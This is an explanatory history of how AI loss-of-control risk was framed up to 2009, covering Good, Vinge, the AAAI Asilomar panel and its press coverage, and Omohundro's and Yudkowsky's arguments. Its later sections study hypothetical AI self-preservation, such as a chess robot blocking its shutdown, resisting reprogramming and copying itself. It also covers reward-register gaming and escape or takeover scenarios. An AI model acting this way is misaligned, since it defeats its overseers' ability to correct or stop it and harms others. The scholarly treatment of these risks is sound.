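# Loss of control over computer-based systems: how AI researchers framed the risk in the late 2000s, and how the framing has changed

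## What did "losing control" of computers mean before 2009?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop important AI systems, or can do so only by giving up a great deal. A power company would lose control in this sense if the software that balances its grid began to do so badly and nobody left on the staff knew how to run the grid without it.

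The worry about losing control of machines is older than the electronic computer. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts its timeline in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The subject reached AI's main scientific society in 2008, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 25 researchers to respond, among other things, to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The AAAI listed the statistician I. J. Good, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories as sources of the concern, but cited no accident or laboratory result.

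### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A machine that could out-think the best physicists, generals and novelists would qualify, but a chess program that beats the world champion doesn't, because it can only play chess.

An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability that might follow once machines can design better machines. For example, an AI system might take a year to design its successor, which might then need only six months to design the next.

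The singularity is a supposed point at which smarter-than-human machines make change too fast to foresee. A government just before that point would be unable to plan for the following decade. Some writers also use the word for the intelligence explosion itself, in which machines rapidly improve their own intelligence. This causes confusion, because a person can accept that such an explosion might happen and still reject everything else that enthusiasts associate with the singularity.

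Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) gives the example of a system that is told to find a cure for cancer and resorts to experimenting on people against their will. Around 2008, the opposite was usually called "Friendly AI", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had coined for systems that act for humanity's benefit.

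Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. If a misaligned system is weak, its owner notices and turns it off. People could also lose control of software that does exactly what they asked, by forgetting how to manage without it.

### What AI could do in 2008

AI at the time consisted of narrow systems, each built for one job. Spam filters learned which words tend to appear in junk mail. The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, used several sensors to adapt to different floors and steer around obstacles. In Newsweek, *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums* (Baker, 2008) credited the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the ideas that made it possible. The public could not yet hail a driverless car, but in November 2007 one from Carnegie Mellon University won a race that the Pentagon's research agency held on mock city streets at a disused air base.

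People still controlled the military systems that attracted most attention. Pilots flew Predator drones remotely, though the drones came close to being machines that could kill on their own, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). In the summer of 2009, a robot that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself was still advanced enough to lead the same article.

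These machines mostly lacked perception. Some programs could recognise speech or pick out objects in photographs, but they made too many mistakes for anyone to rely on them outside controlled conditions. About five years later, in the slides for the talk *Intelligence Explosion*, AAAI panel co-chair Bart Selman gave one main reason why many researchers had changed their minds about the pace of the field: "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". The turning point came in 2012, when, according to Burden, faster hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, a decades-old technique loosely modelled on the brain.

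In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". But in the next sentence they described the use of AI speeding up. Companies were putting it into real applications, some of them very large, toolkits were about to bring the methods to programmers outside research, and reliance on automation was growing. Slow research is a reason to think superintelligence is far off, but not a reason to worry less about dependence on the mediocre systems already in use.

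Bolder forecasts were easy to find. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) told general readers that by 2050 robots whose computers ran 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence. These forecasts were based on the growth of computing power, which had been steady for decades. They included much less about what program the computer should run.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

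The modern form of the idea comes from Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing in the Second World War. Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one, after which science would develop explosively. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

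In the 1962 chapter, Good also hoped for the kind of centralised superintelligence that later authors feared. Good thought the machines should link up until there was only one, under the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. Good also allowed that machines might reach a limit and be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing rather uninspired music and poetry.

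The paper that everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its argument is short:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.

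Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't support that much certainty. They establish that the machine could produce a better successor, while an explosion also requires the later redesigns to come quickly. If every redesign brings the same gain in ability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then the endless series fits into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements are made first, the third arrives only after seven years and the fourth after fifteen. Both cases are consistent with Good's three steps, and much of the later dispute was about which is realistic.

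As Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, people who quote Good's paper usually leave out its opening line, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." They also leave out the condition Good attached to his claim that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so Good didn't expect people to work out the controls themselves.

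By 1970 Good was more worried. Muehlhauser quotes a passage in which Good explains that being ready to cut the power might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In 1998, in a biographical note for a computing award, Good wrote that "survival" in his 1965 opening line should probably be "extinction", since international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines. Barrat found the note among papers kept by Good's assistant, and almost no one seems to have read it before then. People who cited Good in 2008 were therefore mostly citing his more hopeful views from 1965.

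Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, argued that nobody could count on Good's condition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Progress would run away "beyond any hope of control". He also argued that laws against building such machines would fail, because every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else builds them first.

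Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. More usefully, he gave readers a way to tell if the prediction was failing. If the singularity was not on its way, growth in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This test is fair but limited, since continued growth in hardware would not show that the prediction was right. Vinge also conceded that the software would probably take many false starts.

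The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and that people would merge with their machines, which would make a struggle between them for control unlikely. Burden considers Kurzweil far more optimistic than Vinge about humanity's ability to control such systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but argued that it was less likely than Kurzweil's readers supposed and did not excuse neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

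### Who was raising the alarm

By 2008 a handful of people worked on the danger more or less full time, and almost none were in AI departments. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe superintelligence and only later to study the risks of one. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was the best-known engineer who worried about the danger.

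The idea of the singularity was nonetheless gaining respectability in the technology business. Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Jose in October 2008. One attendee concluded in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that the concept would soon be impossible to dismiss as irrelevant, whether or not the singularity ever happened.

Engineers were less enthusiastic. The magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers devoted its June 2008 issue to the subject. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the issue, mostly attacks the hope of uploading one's mind into a computer and living forever. Zorpette complained that the debate was "too rarely a real argument" because the people in it were so fixed on avoiding death. This seems right. Whether people could keep control of very capable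 machines is a separate question from whether Kurzweil would live to 150, but the two were presented together and critics tended to reject both. Selman later said the feeling on the AAAI panel was that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist".

The warnings came from outsiders, but that is weak evidence against them. The insiders knew better than anyone how badly their programs worked, which made them good judges of the next few years. That knowledge helped them less in judging what would happen if the programs one day worked well.

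### Two pictures

People who talked about losing control before 2009 had at least two different things in mind, and they seldom stopped to separate them.

In one picture, a single system escapes at a definite point, after which the system itself obstructs anyone who tries to stop it. Bostrom described the conditions for this in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and efficiency might favour putting the available computing power into one "super-intellect". Vinge was still describing something similar in 2008, in a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the singularity*. A research group runs one experiment after another until one succeeds, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge's precedent was the Slammer worm, malicious code notorious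 for how fast it had spread.

In the other picture, people lose control gradually. They hand over decisions bit by bit, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. The off switch may work throughout, but too much would break if anyone used it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) had seen part of this problem long before, when he warned that people might act too slowly to control fast machines effectively.

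"Gradual loss of control" is largely a later label for this second picture. Writers at the time described reliance on automation, or computers that did a growing share of society's work. The difference in wording matters because a researcher who worried about over-reliance on software in 2008 was usually thinking of accidents, lost jobs or lost skills. That researcher would often have been surprised to hear the worry described as a prediction that humans would permanently lose control.

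An argument against one picture does not automatically count against the other. Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, published in the same magazine issue as Zorpette's essay, denied that powerful AI would spring from a sudden "big bang" and held that it was already evolving in symbiosis with people. If Brooks was right, Vinge's runaway experiment is less likely, but a growing entanglement of people and machines is the very setting in which people could gradually lose control.

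The pictures can also overlap. Muehlhauser quotes an argument that a writer named Cade made in 1966, the year after Good's paper. Cade argued that a nation that had built a superhuman machine would want the machine's advice on policy. If the government limited the data the machine received, the advice would be worse, but if it set no limits, it would virtually have surrendered the country to the machine's judgement. Rival nations would then have to do the same or accept domination. Cade expected this to end with "a single supreme central authority" over the whole Earth, as in the first picture, but in his account governments hand over control themselves because they fear the governments that have already done so.

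## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–09 conclude, and how was it reported?

The AAAI panel was the idea of Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the association. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to the theme of his presidency, "AI in the Open World". The open world is everywhere outside the laboratory, where a system faces situations its designers didn't plan for. A program that plans delivery routes perfectly in simulation, for example, may never have been tested on a flooded road. The theme covered both technical problems of this kind and AI's effects on society.

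Horvitz was also reacting to the public mood. He told The New York Times that over the past five to eight years technologists had been "replacing religion", and that their ideas appealed to people in much the same way as the Rapture, the belief that God will lift the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. He thought computer scientists had to respond to talk of superintelligent machines and of AI running amok. Some panelists also noticed growing urgency among non-experts. The chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example.

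The panel had to study a technical question and also respond to an excited or worried public. Some of the oddities in its findings probably come from doing both at once.

### The charge

Horvitz shared the chair with Selman, of Cornell University. Under the charge, Horvitz and Selman and their 23 colleagues had to:

- consider which successes AI might have and when, including machines with "human-level" abilities or better
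- review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and about "foundational changes in the world" more generally
- think about the economic, legal and ethical problems that capable machines would bring, and how people's relations with computers would change
- suggest what people could do in advance, including whether it would be worth having guidelines for research, or policies to "constrain or bias" how autonomous systems behave.

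On control, the panel's task was to respond to concerns. The charge allowed it to do this either by showing people that the danger was smaller than they thought or by working to reduce it. Horvitz also wanted the panel to address both "myths and potential realities", so the charge left open the possibility that some of the anxieties were justified.

Loss of control here concerns a fairly narrow class of systems. A "computer-based intelligence" is a machine that might come to match or surpass people, and the phrase appears in the charge alongside Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and films about rebellious machines. An airline booking system of 2008 doesn't qualify, even if the airline depends heavily on it.

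### Members and meetings

Most of the members were computer science professors at North American universities. They included Tom Mitchell, who worked on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, and Sebastian Thrun, who had built driverless cars at Stanford. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Joy, Vinge and Kurzweil were not on the panel, so the members knew the most radical claims mainly from the writings of people who weren't there to defend them. The members were well placed to say what AI programs could do, but none of them worked mainly on the argument they had to assess.

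The panel split into three subgroups:

| Subject | Chair |
|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control and guidelines | David McAllester, head of a computer science institute in Chicago |
| The nature and timing of disruptive advances | Milind Tambe, University of Southern California |
| Ethical and legal challenges | David Waltz, Columbia University |

The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met on 21–22 February 2009 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The caption to the group photograph lists 19 names. Grosz, Oren Etzioni, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone are missing from it.

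The panel first presented its work to other researchers on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). According to IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, the session lasted an hour and had six speakers besides the two chairs. Tambe and Waltz spoke for the subgroups on disruptive advances and on law and ethics. McAllester, whose subgroup dealt with control, isn't listed as a speaker.

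On the study's web page, AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz listed two press articles: *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* in The New York Times of 25 July, and *Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?* in New Scientist of 27 July. The chairs didn't publish the interim report, their summary of the findings, until August, so anyone who read either article when it came out had no official findings to compare it with.

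### Findings on control

McAllester's subgroup considered the public's hopes and fears about AI. Its members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. Horvitz and Selman sorted the radical outcomes into utopias, for which they cited Kurzweil, and catastrophes, for which they cited popular novels and films. They wrote that both kinds frighten people, often because both involve humans losing control of the intelligences they create.

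The panel's charge names Good and Vinge, but Horvitz and Selman mention neither in the interim report. Although they write that the participants reviewed earlier work on the intelligence explosion, the only pessimists the report mentions are novelists and film-makers, which makes the pessimistic view look weaker than it was.

In a single sentence, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". These are separate claims, because people could lose control on a large scale without an intelligence explosion or a singularity. For instance, every bank, army and power company could come to rely, over fifty years, on software they could no longer overrule.

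The panel probably never considered that people could lose control more slowly, through growing reliance on automation, so its scepticism is weak evidence against that possibility. The phrase "large-scale loss of control" literally includes it, but the surrounding paragraphs are about robot films and the singularity, so the members were more likely thinking of machines that break free. Elsewhere in the interim report, the chairs mention a "natural increase of reliance on automation" as part of the background to the study, with no sign of alarm.

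The subgroup's members agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification in this sense goes further than testing. A controller with 30 on-off inputs can face about a billion combinations (2³⁰), so a million tests cover only about a tenth of one per cent. Verifying the controller means establishing something about all the combinations at once, for example that a level-crossing barrier never lifts while a train is close.

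The members also reviewed attempts to write rules of conduct for machines that act on their own. The chairs compared some of this work to Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. To apply such a rule to a real machine, an engineer has to define "harm" in terms a program can compute and then show that the program never causes it. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools for this, and thought that progress would be relevant to worries about losing control.

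Some panelists also wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion. They recommended defining the term better and distinguishing classes of accelerating intelligence, to learn how likely each was and what risks it carried. But if the panel had no good definition of an intelligence explosion, it isn't obvious what its members were sceptical of. Their best defence is that AI in 2009 was so limited that every version looked remote. That would justify confidence about the next few years, but much less about the long term, which was the panel's subject.

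### The advice to reassure the public

The subgroup suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted researchers to teach outsiders about AI's benefits and to turn attention back to actionable, shorter-term problems.

The interim report doesn't include the explanation that Horvitz and Selman recommend sharing, or any other argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The closest it comes is a remark, in another context, that AI researchers found their own progress rather disappointing. The chairs also don't give a probability or date for "low likelihood". A reader can't tell whether the panel meant one chance in a million this century or one in twenty by 2050, and the second would be a poor basis for reassurance.

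The reasoning is missing partly because this was an interim report of a few pages, with a full report expected to follow. Such a report can reasonably leave out the reasoning, but this one already included the advice to reassure people.

The word "overall" also covers some disagreement. In the blog post *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with McAllester, who wouldn't commit to a date for the singularity but said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help lines became helpful. He expected an "AI chain reaction" later, in which a computer turns itself into a better computer and then repeats the process. Fortnow disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways computers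 never can.

McAllester's chain reaction is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion. McAllester chaired the subgroup on control and thought such an explosion was certain in the long run and possible by about 2030, but the subgroup's published finding was that it was unlikely. The two positions are consistent if McAllester was outvoted, or if "could happen" meant a small chance. But someone who read only the interim report would not guess that he held this view. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz (2015) later acknowledged "differences of opinion" within the field about loss of control.

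New Scientist's article gives the best indication of how far apart the members were. It reported that they agreed human-level AI was possible in principle, but that their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. The panel's charge covered timing and human-level machines, but the interim report gives no date for such machines and doesn't discuss whether they are possible.

Estimates ranging from 20 to 1,000 years aren't much of a forecast, but they show that at least one member thought human-level AI might come within the careers of researchers then starting out. Such a member could still share the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, because human-level AI needn't lead to one. However, that range is a much less reassuring message than "low likelihood", and it would have been more useful to anyone planning ahead.

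### Findings on shorter-term problems, law and ethics

Tambe's subgroup, on disruptive advances, looked for "rough edges" where AI already affected society or soon would. Its members saw value in using AI to protect privacy, and noted that researchers already had methods for personalising a service without giving up the user's privacy.

The subgroup also wanted better cooperation between people and machines, including "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control". It recommended systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, because people need this information to take over in time. Horvitz's 2014 example of a bad handover was China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985 after the captain disconnected the autopilot. The crew had the authority to take control throughout, but they didn't have a good understanding of what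 the autopilot had been compensating for.

This recommendation is about keeping control, though it came from the subgroup on disruptive advances. The split between subgroups may have mattered, because the members who discussed "control" talked about singularities and robots, while other members discussed handovers and treated them as a design problem that could probably be solved. Nobody in the interim report asks what happens if millions of small handovers all go in one direction.

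The subgroup's most worrying topic was crime. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they knew of no one who had yet used AI advances for malevolent purposes, but that such use was easy to imagine. Future viruses and worms might learn about a person over a long period from many sources of data, then secretly use that knowledge in costly ways. The chairs recommended research on security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

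So the panel was willing to recommend precautions against a kind of crime that had never happened. It had a reason to treat this crime differently from an intelligence explosion. Malware and criminals already existed, and only the learning was missing, whereas almost nothing needed for an intelligence explosion existed. The panel wanted preparatory research in both cases, but it would tell the public to be vigilant about criminals while staying calm about an intelligence explosion.

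Waltz's subgroup considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon. It asked whether existing law could deal with them. If a hospital's software recommends a harmful dose for a reason that neither its maker nor the doctor could have foreseen, it is unclear who should pay, and it becomes less clear the more the doctor is expected to defer to the software. The subgroup also discussed how machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings might affect their users. It called for more research and for help from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

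The word "guidelines" was dropped from the name of McAllester's subgroup between the July briefing and the August interim report. The charge had raised the possibility of guidelines for research, and the conference programme still included the word, but the interim report proposes no guidelines.

### Three versions of the fear

John Markoff's New York Times article must have had many more readers than the charge or the interim report. The three texts describe the loss of control differently.

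| Text | What people might lose control of | What scientists should do |
|---|---|---|
| The charge | "computer-based intelligences" | Review the concern and respond to it |
| The New York Times, July 2009 | "computer-based systems that carry a growing share of society's workload" | Debate whether to limit research |
| Horvitz and Selman, August 2009 | "intelligent systems", though probably not on a large scale | Study how to verify behaviour, and reassure the public |

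Markoff's wording is the broadest. His examples of the workload ran from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone, so his sentence covers even phone systems that nobody would expect to surpass human intelligence. A reader who doesn't believe in superintelligence could still worry that we are handing over a lot of work and might not be able to take it back.

The charge, by contrast, raises the fear of a machine cleverer than its makers that they can't stop. Markoff's headline, about machines that may outsmart man, reflects this older fear, while his sentence about society's workload reflects the newer one. Someone who read both would naturally combine the two fears and conclude that leading scientists were alarmed about machines in general.

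The most vivid danger in the interim report is a criminal with clever malware, followed by software that behaves unexpectedly and a public that worries about the wrong things. The chairs wrote of the panel's "deep enthusiasm and optimism", whereas Markoff had described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed".

Markoff also reported that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences". The phrase is the newspaper's, and Horvitz and Selman write nothing in the interim report about whether a future superintelligence would be centralised. The two versions therefore rule out different things. If twenty companies each built a superintelligent system, slowly and in competition with each other, the result would be consistent with Markoff's sentence, since none of the systems would be highly centralised. It would also be consistent with the chairs'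 scepticism about an intelligence explosion, since development would be slow. Only their scepticism about large-scale loss of control counts against the possibility that people could no longer direct any of the twenty.

No text published by the panel confirms that it considered centralised superintelligence and preferred a more distributed account of the danger, so it would be a mistake to cite the panel for that view. The claim is close to what Markoff reported in a newspaper. He may well have been right about what people said at Asilomar, because he interviewed participants, including Horvitz.

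Each successive account of the panel gave more weight to restricting research. The panel was charged with considering the value of guidelines for research. Markoff reported that the scientists were debating whether there should be limits. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* then said that the scientists hoped to put guidelines in place, and that many of them worried openly that robots able to kill on their own had already arrived. The interim report mentions weapons only as an example in its legal discussion, and all its recommendations about research call for more of it.

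Markoff's article was more measured than its headline. Much of it dealt with criminals who might exploit AI and with threats to jobs. He quoted Mitchell, who had gone to Asilomar optimistic and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". Mitchell came away wanting to be more outspoken, especially about the vast amount of data that companies and others collected about people's lives. If the part about data is left out, he sounds as if he had come to fear superintelligence, rather than like someone worried about privacy.

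Readers had opposite reactions to the article. Fortnow thought it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The investor Chris Dixon, whom Gizmodo quoted, said that the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by how little progress they had made, not worried about making too much. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post, complained that the conference didn't sound very interesting because the panel had apparently looked at near-term issues instead of superhuman AI. Two weeks later the blogger found the panel's charge on the AAAI's home page, judged it "more ambitious" than the article had suggested, and was impressed that the scientists were taking the matter seriously.

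That second impression came from the charge, which is a list of questions, and the interim report's answers were much tamer. The chairs finished the report after a front-page story had told Americans that scientists feared machines might outsmart people, and the coverage may have pushed the chairs to be more reassuring. Nothing in the text proves this, and there was real scepticism among the members regardless of the coverage.

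### The comparison with 1975

The panel met at Asilomar, which invited comparison with a 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The molecular biologists at that meeting produced guidelines for the research, and it became the standard example of scientists regulating themselves before anyone forces them to. Both Markoff and Gizmodo told their readers about the 1975 meeting.

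The chairs liked part of the parallel. They wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also because it symbolised the social responsibility of scientists. They hoped to write a report for scientists and the public that was as crisp and easy to digest as the biologists' report.

Horvitz and Selman added, however, that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research and needed to act urgently, because they had recently learned to modify genetic material and the field was moving fast. AI, in the chairs' view, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and nobody had stopped work on it. Selman later said the meeting was modelled on the one in 1975, but he also recalled no great urgency.

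The chairs were right about the difference between AI and recombinant DNA. The biologists had a technique that already worked, so they could name the experiments that worried them and set rules for each one. An AI researcher in 2009 who wanted to pause dangerous work would have struggled to say which work to pause. Limiting the comparison also made practical sense, because likening AI to recombinant DNA would have raised the question of whether AI needed a moratorium too, and newspapers were already writing about limits on research.

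But the lack of urgency is also an advantage, because scientists who meet before a technology works have more time to prepare and don't yet have to ask colleagues to give up results or companies to give up profits. The panel reasoned this way about criminal uses of AI. It could have done the same for loss of control by listing future results that should prompt the researchers to meet again at Asilomar. McAllester's milestones, easy conversation and self-improvement, would have been a start, but the interim report has no such list.

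### The final report

When Markoff's article appeared, the panel's full report was due in late 2009. In August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote that it had not yet come out. The same sentence appears in the abstract of the interim report that Springer reprinted in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, with short replies by Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel. The publisher may simply have carried the sentence over from 2009, so it does not prove, as people sometimes assume, that there was still no final report three years later.

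The AAAI's own page is better evidence, because in 2026 it still has only the chairs' report, the slides from the July briefing and a link to the Times article. When Grosz presented the study's history to AI researchers in 2015, her link for the "Asilomar study report" led to that page. The AAAI almost certainly never published a final report, and the panel very likely never finished one.

The only remaining sources for the panel's collective view are a few pages by two of its 25 members and a set of slides. There is no record of how many members shared the scepticism about losing control, how strongly they held it, or what evidence would have changed their minds. Any account of their reasons has to rely on what they and their colleagues wrote and said elsewhere.

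## What was the argument that a single superintelligence could escape control?

Between 2005 and 2008, three writers outside university AI departments published the main parts of the argument that one machine could escape human control. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who ran the small research company Self-Aware Systems, explained why a machine with a harmless goal might resist its owners. Yudkowsky explained why the goal might be wrong to begin with, and why the machine's abilities might rise suddenly. Bostrom described a world with a single power at the top. These ideas came from separate texts, though many readers later met them combined in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and some have much better support than others.

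### A chess robot that guards its plug

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expected advanced AI systems of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives, though they need no emotion or instinct, and thought they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot, which hardly anyone would expect to do harm.

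Suppose the robot rates each possible future by the number of games it wins, and always takes the action with the highest expected rating. It wins ten games a day and has another 1,000 days to run, so it can expect 10,000 wins if nobody interferes. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

- Its owner reaches for the plug. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it blocks the socket, with a one-in-five chance of success, it can expect 2,000 wins, so it blocks the socket.
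- Its owner wants to reprogram it to spend half its time on draughts. The new version would rate that future highly, but the present version makes the choice and counts only chess. It expects 5,000 wins instead of 10,000, so it resists.
- With more computing power, it could win twelve games a day. Breaking into other people's computers is then worth 2,000 wins, and nothing in its rating counts the harm to their owners.

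Omohundro describes similar cases on the Self-Aware Systems website. The programmers wrote nothing about survival or theft. Both arise because the system has a goal, can predict consequences, and has nothing in its goal that rules them out. The system copies itself for the same reasons. A system with copies in many places loses little when someone destroys one of them, as Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains, so shutting down a single machine would no longer stop it.

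Few AI programs in 2008 rated whole futures like this. Omohundro expected more capable ones to end up doing so, because of a theorem from economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person would drive in circles, using up time and energy without being better off. According to the theorem, an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it had a consistent numerical rating of outcomes, which economists call a utility function. A system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove its own inconsistencies.

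The theorem supports less than Omohundro needed, because it restricts how preferences fit together but not what they are. A robot that rates futures highest when it shuts down on request is just as consistent as one that rates them by chess wins. The drives come from goals that more time and resources help to achieve. Many useful goals are like that, so the argument is still a good reason for care.

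*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, which can only choose among legal moves and so can't act to protect their power supply. But Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its own plug, and it can take actions that affect the plug. Omohundro's argument therefore didn't apply to most AI of 2008, but it would apply to later systems that could plan in the real world.

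Omohundro acknowledged exceptions. A system in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals to deter them, an example he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. He also thought the exact wording of a goal mattered a great deal. A chess robot told to maximise the number in its "games won" register can simply increase the number and stop playing chess.

He had little hope of preventing self-improvement. Designers could hide the robot's code from it or give it an aversion to changing itself, but a capable system would look for a way around either measure, and he thought it hopeless to try to "whack all the moles". He proposed building respect for property and human values into the system's goals, and creating a society that reliably punishes bad behaviour. He told an audience in November 2007 that ordinary people wouldn't be strong enough to do the punishing,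 so other AI systems would have to.

Punishment works only while no system is stronger than all the others combined. Omohundro's drives therefore explain why a machine might resist its owners, but showing that it would win requires further claims about speed and rivals.

### Failure without malice

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) begins with the mistakes people make when they imagine other minds. It appeared in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes, but a draft existed by August 2006. Yudkowsky wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

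People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because all humans have much the same brain. Evolution can build complex organs only out of genes that nearly everyone shares. If an organ needed ten genes, and each were present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have the full set. AI systems need not resemble people or each other in this way. Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot, and wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

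He concluded that it is a fallacy to assume a superintelligence would do something, whether curing diseases or wiping out humanity, just because it could. Both optimists and pessimists tend to forget this. He called it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the idea that very clever machines will fill the future with enormous cheesecakes because they will be able to bake them.

Omohundro's claim about systems of any design looks like the kind of generalisation that Yudkowsky warned against, but the two are compatible if systems with different final goals use similar means to reach them. One system's goal might be to win at chess and another's to make cheesecakes, but both can use computers and electricity. However, some possible minds don't plan for the long term, and neither author showed how likely engineers were to build minds that do.

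Yudkowsky divided failures into two overlapping types. In a philosophical failure, the designers aim at the wrong thing, so that success wouldn't help anyone. In a technical failure, they aim at the right thing but misunderstand their own code. He illustrated the second with a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about an army program trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seemed to work until someone noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, and that the program had learned to recognise the weather.

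A weak system that makes this mistake is merely useless, but a very powerful one might achieve the wrong goal. If its designers train it to value smiling human faces, for instance, it might cover everything within reach with microscopic pictures of smiles. The system has no hostility towards anyone, but people are, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

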